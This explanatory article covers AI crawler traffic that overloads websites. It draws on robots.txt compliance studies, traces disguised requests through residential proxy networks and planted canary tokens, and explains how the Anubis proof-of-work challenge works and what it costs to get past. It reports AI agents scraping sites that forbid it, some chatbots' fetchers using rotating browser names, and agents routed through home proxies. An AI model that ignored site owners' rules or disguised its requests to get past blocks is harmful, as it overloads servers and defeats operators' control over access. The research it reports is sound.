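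Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* explains that Google relies on the same browser comparison as Perplexity. But Google's list of user-triggered fetchers also includes Feedfetcher, which crawls news feeds for Google News. Feedfetcher checks feeds repeatedly whether or not anyone is reading, so the "user-triggered" category includes more than requests made when a person opens a page.

Anthropic's promise has limits too, since it covers only three named robots. A separate document covers Claude-Agent, the browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude's tasks. Anthropic also advises owners against blocking its network addresses, because its robots then can't read robots.txt. An operator whose server is failing may not want to wait for the robots to read that file. According to Search Engine Journal, only 9% of European sites use robots.txt to disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

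### Legitimate requests can still overload a server

A person may read a page through an assistant, just as they may read it with a screen reader or without its adverts. Blocking the assistant can also cost the site money. Marek Prokop, a Czech search consultant, spent an hour planning a home temperature system with Claude, then asked it to find the parts at Alza, a large online retailer. Alza's site blocked Claude, and Prokop gave up on an order worth about 5,000 crowns, according to Lupa.cz's *Zakázali mi v e-shopu agenta*. Alza said it didn't want to block customers who use AI tools, and changed its settings.

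Suppose a volunteer project is in the news, and 500 people ask an AI assistant about it within a minute. If the assistant opens 20 pages for each question, the site receives 10,000 requests. Five hundred people following a link in the same news story would mostly have opened one page, served from the site's cache. If the server can build five pages a second and the assistant opens the same 20 pages for everyone, the server builds them in four seconds and answers the other requests from the cache. If every question leads to different pages, the server needs 33 minutes to build them, and the site may go down even though nobody has done anything unreasonable.

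Cloudflare's position that a well-behaved bot obeys the site's rules doesn't solve this problem either. An owner can use robots.txt to allow or refuse an assistant, but the standard has no way to limit how many pages it requests at once. To protect the site during traffic surges, the owner would have to refuse every assistant all year, even those that request a single page when traffic is low.

A limit on simultaneous requests would suit the problem better and would delay users only slightly. If Perplexity had requested Skála's 20 pages two at a time, and the shop had needed 0.2 seconds for each, the pages would have taken about two seconds plus network delays. An assistant's operator could also keep a fetched page for a few minutes and reuse it for everyone who asks, at least when the question isn't about price or stock.

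An AI company can do both for requests that pass through its own servers, but this is harder with agents that run on users' own computers, such as browser extensions. *FP-Agent* notes that these agents' requests come from home connections and often carry an ordinary browser's name. A thousand of them may visit the same online shop at the same time with no shared queue to slow them down, and the shop can't easily tell that they are related.

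## Experiments on whether crawlers obey robots.txt

To check the complaint that AI crawlers ignore robots.txt, researchers have set rules on sites they control and recorded what each bot did. Logs from overloaded servers are poor evidence because a crawler that reads the rules and leaves makes only one short entry, and many of the visitors that stay use false names. In the two main studies, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed a complete ban, but ByteDance's didn't. Both studies also found many lesser-known bots that never requested the file.

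### Four versions of one file

Kim and colleagues, at Duke University, first collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days. That averages one request every 32 seconds per site, so the study describes how bots behave on sites that are coping well. The researchers then took one busy site and replaced its robots.txt every two weeks, each time with a stricter version:

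1. the usual file, with hardly any restrictions
2. a request to wait 30 seconds between page requests
3. permission to visit only one area of the site
4. a ban on the whole site

At the university's request, the researchers exempted some search engines' bots from the two strictest versions of robots.txt, presumably to protect its place in search results. The experiment therefore can't show whether Googlebot would have obeyed a ban.

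Kim and colleagues give each bot a compliance ratio, the share of its requests that followed the rule in force. When robots.txt required a 30-second delay, they count requests that came at least 30 seconds after the previous one. When it permitted only one area of the site, they count requests for pages in that area. When it banned bots from the whole site, robots.txt was the only file a bot was still allowed to fetch, so the ratio is the share of its requests that were for that file. A bot that read robots.txt once and then fetched 39 pages would score 1/40, or 0.025. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, scored 0.028 under the ban.

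The average compliance ratio was 0.618 for the delay, 0.314 for the permitted area and 0.261 for the ban, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Under the ban, however, few bots scored near the average. Of the 28 bots with individual scores, 11 reached at least 0.9, 14 stayed below 0.05, and only three were in between. Weighting all 28 equally gives averages of 0.63 for the delay, 0.44 for the permitted area and 0.43 for the ban, so by this measure bots obeyed the ban about as well as the permitted-area rule. The published averages differ from these, so they must include more bots or give some of them more weight.

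| Bot | Promise to obey robots.txt | 30-second delay | One permitted area | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot | Yes | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User | Yes | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | Yes | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | No | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider | No | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
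| HeadlessChrome | Unknown | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

Chrome identifies itself as HeadlessChrome when a program runs it without a visible window. Anybody can use it this way, so HeadlessChrome's scores don't reflect the behavior of any one company.

Bots whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt were more likely to obey it. All 11 bots that obeyed the ban belong to operators that had made this promise, and none of the ten bots without a known promise scored above 0.4. But seven bots whose operators had made the promise also scored below 0.4, including two of Microsoft's link-preview programs, which scored zero.

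Only 30% of GPTBot's requests stayed inside the permitted area, yet it obeyed the ban perfectly. The gap was even wider for ChatGPT-User. A company that didn't care about robots.txt would be unlikely to obey only the strictest version, so the bots may have misread a rule that combined a ban with an exception, or used an old copy of the file for part of the two weeks.

Applebot may also have failed the test while following robots.txt as Apple intends. According to Apple's documentation, when a robots.txt file has rules for Googlebot but none for Applebot, Applebot follows Googlebot's. The Duke file gave Googlebot special access, so if it didn't mention Applebot, Apple's crawler would have treated the site as open while the researchers counted every page it fetched as a violation.

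### How much the ratio can show

The delay score overstates obedience because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests in the first two weeks, before they were asked to. A bot that makes 100 evenly spaced visits a day, for example, leaves more than 14 minutes between them. Nine of the 34 bots in the delay test never opened robots.txt. One of these, a crawler from the search-marketing company BrightEdge, still scored a perfect 1.000, and a program that fetches images for Slack scored 0.917, but both scored zero during the ban.

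A single visit also counts as compliance, since there is no second request to measure against. If each address counts as a separate visitor, this raises the scores of crawlers that spread their requests over many addresses. The swarm at LWN would score close to 1 while sending the server several requests a second, because each address made only two or three requests a week.

Duke's test, though, required a longer crawl-delay than most sites that set one. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), published by the web scraping company Zyte, counts 1,373 sites that set a crawl-delay. Nearly 45% of them set it to ten seconds and fewer than 5% set it to 30. A bot that waits 15 seconds between requests would comply with the crawl-delay on most of those sites but fail Duke's test.

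The ban score has a different weakness, because it depends on how often a bot reads robots.txt as well as on how many forbidden pages it fetches. A bot that fetches one forbidden page a day scores 0.5 if it reads the file once a day and 0.96 if it reads it every hour, although the harm is the same. Scores near 0 or 1 are still clear enough, but PerplexityBot's 0.202 is harder to interpret. That is about four page requests for each reading of robots.txt, which could come from a bot that partly obeys or from one that ignores the rules but checks them often.

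Small differences between bots mean little in any case. Bytespider's delay score is 0.398 in one of the paper's tables and 0.35 in another.

### How often bots re-read the file

Many bots in the Duke logs never checked robots.txt, or went much longer than the standard's 24 hours between checks. In the tests of the permitted area and the ban, 15 of 47 bots never checked it.

Kim and colleagues measured how often the other bots returned to robots.txt on three of the 36 sites, all with the same simple version of the file. They divided the 40 days into equal periods, repeating the analysis for lengths of 12, 24, 48, 72 and 168 hours. A bot passed for a given length only if it fetched the file in every period. AI assistants and AI search crawlers did worst, with fewer than 40% passing even when the periods were a week long. General scrapers and archive crawlers usually returned to the file within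 12 hours if they read it at all.

The low figure for assistants may partly reflect how people use them, since an assistant's bot has no reason to read a site's robots.txt in a week when nobody asks about that site. If Kim and colleagues counted such weeks as failures, the figure is weaker evidence of disobedience than it seems. A fair test is whether an assistant has a recent copy of robots.txt when it fetches a page, which the published percentages don't measure.

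Slow re-reading of robots.txt also affects scores in the main experiment. A bot that first saw the ban on the eighth day of the two weeks, and obeyed it from then on, would already have fetched forbidden pages for a week. At 100 pages a day, it would have fetched 700 and would score close to zero, like Bytespider. But a bot that stops late is much less of a problem for the operator of an overloaded site than one that never stops.

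### Forged and missing names

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* classifies bots by the names they give, which anyone can forge. A scraper that calls itself Googlebot receives Googlebot's privileges, and Google is blamed for what it does. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a later study of robots.txt files, summarizes the Duke result as moderate compliance by AI bots, with some of the failures due to forged names.

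Forged requests probably explain only a little of the disobedience. Kim and colleagues looked for bots that sent at least 90% of their requests from one company's network, and treated the rest as suspect. They flagged 18 bots, most with fewer than five suspect requests on average. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103. A Skype preview program had one of the highest shares, with 26 out of 831, or 3%. If 3% of a perfectly obedient bot's requests were forged, its score would fall to about 0.97, whereas the Skype program scored zero under the ban.

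Other sites may see much more forgery, because Duke's filters turn away visitors that claim a well-known bot's name but come from the wrong address, which kept many impostors out of the logs. The method also fails when forgeries outnumber genuine requests, because it assumes that a bot's most common network is the real one.

A bigger gap is that the table leaves out disguised crawlers, such as those posing as an ordinary copy of Chrome, because they have no bot name to score. The closest available data covers general-purpose tools. Under the ban, HeadlessChrome scored 0.011, and python-requests, a popular package for fetching pages from a program, scored 0.007. These scores suggest that people who crawl without naming themselves seldom follow the rules, but not that they work for AI companies.

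### A ban from the first day

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) built two small websites that banned AI crawlers from the start, which avoided the problem of bots working from an old copy of robots.txt. One site had a single rule for all crawlers, and the other had a separate rule naming each AI crawler. The researchers linked to the sites from their own pages and waited for crawlers from September 2024 to March 2025, a period extended for the paper's final version. They also checked the bots' network addresses, which makes it less likely that they blamed a company for someone else's bot.

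Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider read the file but fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which puzzled the researchers because nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT about the site.

The two studies agree on Amazonbot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Bytespider but disagree on Applebot. The Googlebot rule could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' sites either applied one rule to all crawlers or named Applebot directly, so there was no special permission for Googlebot that Applebot could follow.

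The seven-out-of-nine result comes from a small sample that leaves out every crawler that didn't visit. The researchers' list had 21 real AI crawlers, so 12 went untested, including PerplexityBot. Liu and colleagues list a promise by Perplexity to respect robots.txt, but Kim and colleagues list no such promise.

In a second test from the same paper, in November 2024, the researchers asked AI assistants to open the two sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's own fetchers read robots.txt and stopped. Liu and colleagues also examined the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's app store, where other companies offer add-ons that can fetch pages through their own servers. They found 23 separate crawlers behind these apps, and only one read the rules and obeyed them. Twenty never fetched robots.txt, one seldom did, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly.

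A site owner might see OpenAI's declared fetcher obey a robots.txt rule while another company's fetcher, acting for a ChatGPT user, ignores it. An app that opens one page at a time puts little load on a server, but the result shows that many small operators don't check robots.txt.

### Tests of assistants and agents in 2026

Both studies were completed before December 2025, when OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. Its perfect compliance score in the Duke study and its compliance when Liu and colleagues asked it to visit were therefore recorded under the old policy.

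Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* describes a newer test of 12 assistants. The testers made pairs of similar pages, one open and one disallowed by robots.txt, and put a different secret code on every page. If an assistant reports the code from the open page but never requests the disallowed page, it has probably obeyed the rule. An assistant that can't reach the web would fail on both pages. The codes also reveal when an assistant invents a page's contents. Many of the assistants requested pages without a documented crawler name, so a site owner would have had no name to block in robots.txt.

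*ScrapeBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Imperial, Slate and Kolt, tests AI agents by telling them to scrape 1,626 popular websites whose terms of service or robots.txt explicitly prohibit scraping. Most of the agents complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time.

This result is compatible with ClaudeBot's and GPTBot's perfect scores because the experiments test different things. A company programs its own crawler to check robots.txt before each visit. An agent may get a user instruction that conflicts with a website's rules, and in the benchmark the agents nearly always followed the user. The benchmark also covers terms of service, so its result doesn't measure compliance with robots.txt alone. Still, it suggests that an AI company's careful crawling policy won't protect a site from that company's models when a user tells them to collect the site's pages.

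### Why operators see more disobedience than researchers

Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* reports that AI scrapers and data providers follow robots.txt at a rate of 97.8%. It also reports that the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading publishers cover, on average, only 21% of the known AI scrapers and data providers. A crawler that a file neither names nor includes in a general ban can fetch every page and still comply. This limited coverage helps reconcile the 97.8% rate with the complaints from open-source projects and with Duke's average of 0.261.

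Most ordinary sites have no rule against AI crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million reachable websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found that 45,837 of them, or 1.3%, opted out of AI training. The number of sites that forbid crawling is somewhat higher than this count suggests, because it excludes robots.txt files that ban every crawler from the whole site. But many of the opt-outs, including 81% of those in the Czech Republic, forbid training on the content but not fetching it.

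Counts of violations have a similar limitation. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* points out that a new agent may have few recorded violations in TollBit's figures only because it is so obscure that few sites have rules against it.

When a site does ban AI crawlers, the share of logged requests that break the ban overstates the share of crawlers that disobey, because crawlers that obey make very few requests. For example, a site might ban ten crawlers that would otherwise each fetch 10,000 pages a day. Nine obey and request only robots.txt, once a day, while the tenth ignores the ban. The log then shows 10,009 AI requests a day, and 99.9% of them break the ban, even though 90% of the crawlers obeyed and the ban prevented 90% of the load.

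How much a robots.txt ban would help depends on where a site's traffic comes from. At the Interactive Fiction Archive, GPTBot and ClaudeBot together made 25% of the requests, and both obeyed a full ban in both experiments, so banning them would probably remove that traffic. At the Semantic Lab, only 15% of the requests came from bots that identified themselves. Even if all of those bots obeyed a ban, the lab's two processors would still have to handle 850,000 requests a day.

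Operators who want AI companies to read their pages without overloading their servers can use robots.txt to request a delay between requests, but the experiments give less reason to trust a delay than a ban. Google ignores the crawl-delay line. Anthropic supports it, but fewer than half of ClaudeBot's requests in the Duke experiment kept to the 30-second delay.

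## Tracing traffic that hides its origin

The log of an overloaded server contains two main clues to who is responsible: the name each visitor gives and the network address it used. Undeclared crawlers give an ordinary browser's name and often send their requests through people's home internet connections, so both clues point to someone else. In 2026, Google and the FBI acted against two networks that supply such connections, and researchers traced some disguised requests to particular chatbots. Nobody seems to have traced any of the large swarms that hit open-source projects to a named company.

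### What a log entry leaves out

Even a familiar bot name is weak evidence of who sent a request. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that six machines in Google's cloud visited a set of decoy servers over six days under the name GrokBot. They stole 53 planted login keys for Amazon's cloud and tried to use them on its AI service within ten seconds of each theft. An operator who trusted the name would have blamed the thefts on xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

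A browser's name doesn't identify who is running a scraper, and an IP address helps little if it appears only once. On NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, Chris Adams wrote in July 2025 that AI scrapers were apparently using botnets (groups of hijacked machines) and often made a single request from each address. In that case, blocking an address after it misbehaves is too late. At git.kernel.org, each scraper address makes three to five requests and never returns, so 6 million requests a day would require 1.2 to 2 million addresses.

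The operator of a website sees only the home connection that one of these requests came through. To trace the request further, an investigator would have to identify the device that relayed it, the company that runs the proxy network, possibly a reseller, and finally the customer, who may be collecting pages for someone else.

### How a television ends up fetching web pages

A residential proxy company needs software running on devices in very many homes. When a customer requests a page, one of the devices fetches it and passes it back, so the website receives the request from the household's IP address.

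Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that some devices have proxy software on them before anyone buys them, and others get it when their owner installs an app with hidden proxy code. Proxy companies sometimes pay app developers to include the code, according to Briefly's *Google cripples IPIDEA proxy network abused by crims*. Other apps openly offer people money for their "unused bandwidth".

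Televisions are a common target for proxy software. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the proxy-tracking company Spur found proxy code in 42% of apps for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Most of the no-name streaming boxes on large shopping sites come with proxy software or require it.

Site operators had blamed paid households, hacked computers and apps for the home IP addresses in their logs. These explanations could all be correct, even for a single network. Google found code from one proxy company, NetNut, both in TV software and in add-ons for Badbox 2.0, a large botnet.

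### The actions against IPIDEA and NetNut

On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had taken legal action to remove the domains of IPIDEA, one of the world's largest residential proxy networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) describes IPIDEA as a Chinese company. Researchers had seen about 8.5 million proxies connecting to its servers and thought the true number was closer to 10 or 11 million.

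Google worked with Cloudflare, Spur and the network company Lumen to disrupt IPIDEA, and said this cut the network's pool of devices by millions, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*. Google's main evidence of misuse concerned hacking. In one week, it saw more than 550 threat groups hiding behind IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. That count doesn't measure how much of IPIDEA's traffic came from crawlers.

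Google's disruption of IPIDEA had a limited effect on the wider proxy trade. Google had already warned of "significant overlaps across providers", in a statement that Fisher quotes in *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026). After losing devices, IPIDEA bought capacity from competitors and resold it. NetNut also became more popular, according to Benjamin Brundage of Synthient, which tracks proxies.

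On 2 July, the FBI announced that it had seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a service owned by Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. Two weeks earlier, KrebsOnSecurity had reported that several security firms had concluded NetNut was linked to Popa, a botnet that had been relaying traffic through people's TV boxes for four years. Google estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. The central allegation is that the devices' owners had given little or no consent.

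This case is more directly linked to crawling. KrebsOnSecurity lists mass content scraping among NetNut's main uses, along with advertising fraud and account takeovers, but doesn't give the share of each or identify the scrapers' customers.

Alarum denied the allegations in June, saying the security firms' reports contained "demonstrably inaccurate assertions and flawed deductions", and rejected the word "botnet", according to Red Sky Alliance. It said the software lets people share bandwidth and doesn't put their devices under the control of malware. TechSpot notes that Alarum had previously described the service as consensual. After the seizure, its lawyer said the company would cooperate fully and help investigators find anyone who had misused its infrastructure. The seizure alone doesn't show what the devices' owners had agreed to.

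### How much capacity disappeared

Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* gives the most detailed measurement of the effect. Layer3 Intel, which sells data about proxies, had been sending about 2 million requests an hour through NetNut to map its addresses. It saw about 1.2 million different addresses every hour, so one to two hours' worth would be enough to supply the git.kernel.org scrapers for a day. The network went offline within about 60 hours of the first decline.

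Layer3 Intel had counted 33 million IP addresses on NetNut over its last 30 days. That count is consistent with Google's estimate of at least 2 million devices, because internet providers keep reassigning home IP addresses and NetNut also drew on partners' networks. If there were exactly 2 million devices, each would have used an average of about 16 addresses in the month.

In the two weeks after the shutdown, 28% of those addresses were still reachable through Bright Data, a competitor that advertises that its device owners have consented. This isn't the share of devices that moved to Bright Data, because many addresses were in both networks before the shutdown. At that time, 39% of NetNut's addresses had appeared in Bright Data's pool during the same 30 days. Finding an address in both networks also doesn't prove that they use the same device, since an address can pass to another household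 and several homes can share one.

Layer3 Intel's comparison with an ordinary month is more informative. Within two weeks of the seizure, 16.9 million of NetNut's addresses reappeared on competing networks. Reappearance rates from early June, before the seizure, implied that about 18 million should have done so. Layer3 Intel therefore estimates that the seizure removed 1.06 million addresses, or 3% of those seen in NetNut's last month. It sees more than 70 million proxy addresses in use at any time, so by this estimate the whole market shrank by about 1.5%.

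Outsiders can't check these counts, and Layer3 Intel argues forcefully that Google chose its targets to protect its own search results from scrapers. But the comparison with June doesn't depend on Google's motive.

No site operator appears to have reported a fall in load after either action. Scrapers were still keeping 14 to 16 of git.kernel.org's processor cores busy in August, a month after NetNut went offline. Without comparable figures from June, nobody can tell whether the load had dropped. However, a 1.5% cut in the supply of addresses would be hard to notice on any server.

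### Following the text into a chatbot's answer

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, avoided the address problem by checking where the text ended up. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks that the server filled differently for every visitor. One visitor might read that an artist came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said Los Angeles, it had probably drawn on the second visitor's copy.

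The researchers counted each combination of a user-agent string and a network as one visitor, and recorded 4,042 visitors. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 repeated planted details. To rule out lucky guesses, they required at least two matching details from the same visitor's copy. They also discarded 928 of the 2,325 first-round matches, mostly numbers that a chatbot could have produced by chance.

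Six chatbots (Baidu's ERNIE, xAI's Grok, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Reka and Upstage's Solar) returned text that the sites had served to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Blocking every known AI crawler by name would not have stopped these visitors.

Kimi was the most extreme case. Its answers contained text served under 21 different browser or app names. Each name had between four and nine matches, all from a single site, so chance can't explain the pattern. Grok, by contrast, returned text fetched under one Chrome name from 19 of the 20 sites. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection.

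It's less certain that Moonshot AI ran the program that fetched the pages, because the markers identify only the chatbot that received the text. A company that sells web data could have fetched them. Kimi evidently used at least one outside source, since some of its answers contained text that the sites had given only to Google's crawler.

Such indirect supply is common. Ten of the 18 chatbots returned text collected by the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, including several with no publicly known arrangement with the search engine. The requests attributed to Google came from its own network, so nobody had impersonated its crawler. When a chatbot relies entirely on a search engine's copy, answering a question puts no extra load on the site. Many chatbots could still describe the sites a week after the researchers had taken them offline.

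ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini returned only text collected by declared bots or search crawlers. That is some evidence in their favour, but the study covered 20 small sites and questions sent from one American campus, and a company may use other methods elsewhere. It was also too short to reveal much about training crawlers, and it didn't measure server load.

### Recognising agents by how they browse

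Fingerprinting combines details of how a program opens a connection, what its browser reports about the machine, and how it types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Three 2026 studies tested this on AI agents, each with its own test website: *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues), *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues) and *FP-Agent*. Their best results are close to perfect. The table gives some results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses visitors or mislabels them.

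| Study | Agents tested | Human visitors | Best result | Result with less to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | The researchers, on two Linux machines | 99.3% accuracy | 60% from the address, 45% from the connection's set-up |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 people on one laptop | 100% accuracy | F1 just over 0.6 after three requests |
| *FP-Agent* | 7 | 56 students on their own computers | F1 of 1.00 | F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 from behavior on an unfamiliar task |

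The human samples are a weak point because if everyone uses the same laptop, a classifier may learn to recognise the laptop. Kang and colleagues tested for this by removing details that could identify the machine, and accuracy on complete visits stayed at 100% because the agents' behavior was distinctive. But they measured that behavior on seven pages designed to bring out differences between agents.

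An agent's behavior also depends on its task. *FP-Agent*'s scores from behavior alone fell sharply on a task missing from its training data, but adding browser details raised them to between 0.93 and 0.97. It can recognise only the seven agents it was trained on.

If a classifier mistook 0.7% of people for bots, a site with 100,000 human readers a day would turn away 700 of them. None of the studies measured this false-positive rate on a public website.

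The main difficulty for an overloaded server is that each address in a swarm shows very little behavior to study. An address that fetches three pages and disappears gives the classifier about as much data as it had in the early test by Kang and colleagues. The score from that test covers ten kinds of visitor, including several similar agents, so separating people from programs may be easier. But many bulk crawlers never run the page scripts that record scrolling and mouse movement. The three conventional crawlers in the study were easy to recognize from their connections, but they weren't trying to hide.

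Fayolle and colleagues also found that "stealth" settings often made agents easier to detect, because the altered details contradicted one another. Two commercial services, Browser Use and Skyvern, each sent visits from more than 30 networks, which the researchers attribute to residential proxies that the services advertise. This is direct evidence that some AI agents use home connections, but it doesn't identify the customers. A fingerprint can't identify them either, because thousands of unrelated people may use the same agent.

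### Who sends the undeclared traffic

Strong evidence links AI companies to disguised requests that fetch pages to answer users' questions. The planted markers link six chatbots to requests sent under browser names, and Cloudflare caught disguised requests made for Perplexity to domains that almost nobody else knew about. Wikimedia has traced millions of requests to agents that it believes OpenAI operated.

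The evidence linking AI laboratories to the bulk crawls that overload small sites is mostly circumstantial. The laboratories want large amounts of text, and complaints about the crawls grew as the AI industry did. This makes the laboratories likely buyers of the crawled text, but nobody seems to have shown one routing its training crawler through people's televisions.

Data brokers fit the pattern of the swarms better. A company that sells web pages has a reason to collect everything and to hide that it is doing so, and scraping is among the main uses of the proxy networks. Layer3 Intel describes a business that sells Google search results collected through these networks. The unexplained search-engine text in chatbots' answers also suggests that somebody supplies such data to AI companies. There is therefore fairly good evidence that this trade exists, but the evidence that it caused any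 particular outage is weak, because no published record connects a broker to an overloaded site. NetNut's customer records might show such a connection, but nobody has published them.

Small developers have crawled carelessly. Scrapy, which anyone can run, made 43% of the requests in the Interactive Fiction Archive's log, and most of the fetchers behind ChatGPT's add-on apps never requested robots.txt. But these clients either identified themselves or opened pages for a user. Weird Gloop also suspects hobbyists with residential proxies, but this is unconfirmed. A single developer would have little use for every commit in 922 forks, though one might crawl them by accident.

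There is strong evidence that people with no interest in AI training use the same home IP addresses. Google counted 316 groups of attackers on NetNut in one week of June 2026, and the thieves posing as GrokBot were trying to steal login keys. On shopping sites and sites with valuable accounts, such visitors could make up much of the disguised traffic. They are unlikely to explain crawls of old wiki revisions or regional water data, which offer nothing to steal. Price-comparison and search-marketing bots were around before the surge, so they can't easily explain why it began when it did.

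WIRED has reported a wave of traffic from China that remains unexplained. ERNIE, Kimi and Qwen, three of the six chatbots that returned text fetched under browser names, belong to Chinese companies that would have a use for the pages, but the marker study doesn't connect them to this wave. The location of the IP addresses is weak evidence of who sent the traffic, because rented servers and proxies let a sender appear to be almost anywhere.

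## Proof-of-work challenges

An operator who can't tell who is behind many addresses can still make each visitor pass a test before the server builds a page. Anubis, which GNOME and git.kernel.org installed, does this with a small computation called a proof-of-work challenge. Xe Iaso released it in early 2025, after scrapers overloaded Iaso's own git server. Anubis has reduced the load on several sites, probably more because badly built crawlers can't take the test than because the computation burdens them.

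Duke University Libraries' *Impact of bots* describes why operators wanted proof-of-work challenges. People normally send the libraries' catalogue about one request a second, but it was receiving more than 40 when bots brought it down. Staff had tried blocking addresses, but the bots used too many. When staff added server capacity, the bots used that up too. The libraries began installing Anubis in June 2025.

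### How Anubis works

Anubis runs in front of a website and receives every request first. Iaso, in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, describes how the original version handled a visitor:

1. If the visitor's user-agent string doesn't contain the word "Mozilla", Anubis lets the request through. Nearly all browsers include that word, and so do most scrapers that pose as browsers.
2. If the string contains the word and the visitor has no valid pass, Anubis sends a short page with a script and a string of characters, the challenge.
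3. The script adds a number to the end of the challenge and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result, a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. It tries one number after another until a hash begins with the required count of zeros.
4. The browser sends the successful number back. Anubis computes that one hash, and if the zeros are there, it issues a signed cookie that serves as a pass for a week.
5. The browser attaches the cookie to its later requests, and Anubis forwards them to the website. It rechecks a random selection of the answers.

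In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy gives an example from the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive. The challenge was 5d737f0600ff2dd, and the site required a hash starting with four zeros. The first number that worked was 47,224, which produced a hash beginning 000043f7.

The visitor has to try numbers until one works, because nobody knows a practical way to predict which one will. The server needs only a single hash to check the answer. Iaso took the idea from Hashcash, a proposal to require a small computation for every email sent. Iaso writes in *docs/design* that someone who sends a few emails a week would hardly notice, but a bulk advertiser would have to do a prohibitive amount of computation.

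The original version built each challenge from the current week and details of the request, including the visitor's IP address, browser name and language settings. A scraper that switches to a new IP address should therefore need a new pass.

### Sixteen times the work for each zero

A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a hash has a 1 in 16<sup>d</sup> chance of beginning with d zeros. Finding such a hash takes 16<sup>d</sup> attempts on average, and each extra zero multiplies that number by 16.

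The time this takes depends on the machine. When kernel.org announced its plans for Anubis, one reader replied to Ryabitsev-Prime that a phone had computed 1,200 hashes a second on the test site. Ormandy measured about 2.1 million a second on a small cloud machine that Google offers for free. The middle speed in the table is an assumption for a phone that isn't unusually slow.

| Zeros required | Expected attempts | Slow phone, 1,200 a second | Faster phone, 100,000 a second | Cloud machine, 2.1 million a second |
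|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 55 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 15 minutes | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 3.9 hours | 2.8 minutes | 8 seconds |

These are averages, and solving times vary widely with luck, which *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) lists among the drawbacks of hash puzzles. Half of all visitors finish within 69% of the average number of attempts, but one in 20 needs more than three times the average. With five zeros, that visitor waits over half a minute on the faster phone.

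A crawler's cost per page depends mostly on how many pages it fetches with each pass. The next table uses an assumed rental price of three cents an hour for a processor core like Ormandy's.

| Pages fetched per pass | Cost of a million pages, 4 zeros | 5 zeros | 6 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.26 | $4.17 | $67 |
| 3 | $0.09 | $1.39 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $0.0003 | $0.004 | $0.07 |

A crawler that stays at one address and keeps its Anubis cookie spends almost nothing on solving challenges. Anubis doesn't limit how many pages the cookie covers, so the crawler can request pages at any speed during the week the cookie is valid, unless the operator has set a separate rate limit. A scraper that uses a new address for every few pages spends several hundred times as much per page, but its computing bill is still very small.

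### The dispute over the cost

Anubis shows waiting visitors an economic explanation for the delay. Feedbagel's *Website Implements Anubis Proof-of-Work System to Block AI Scraping* quotes this text, which describes the extra load as "ignorable" for an individual but says that "it adds up" for a mass scraper.

Ormandy disputed this in a post that Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025) covered that August. Ormandy estimated the number of sites using Anubis from the 11,508 people who had bookmarked it on GitHub. Getting a pass for every site, at a difficulty of four zeros, would take about six minutes on the free cloud machine, and each pass would last a week. Ormandy argued that an AI company with a data centre would not notice the extra computation, but people with old or slow devices would.

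The calculation assumes that a crawler needs only one pass per site. The operator Symbiote, discussing the post, had just seen over a million requests arrive from more than 500,000 addresses. Another reader replied that such a scraper would need 500,000 passes for that one site. That is a fair correction, but 500,000 passes at four zeros take only 4.3 hours of processor time, which costs about 13 cents at the price assumed above. Even if the scraper used as many addresses on each of Ormandy's 11,508 sites, the weekly bill would be around $1,500, which might deter a hobbyist but probably not a company that sells data.

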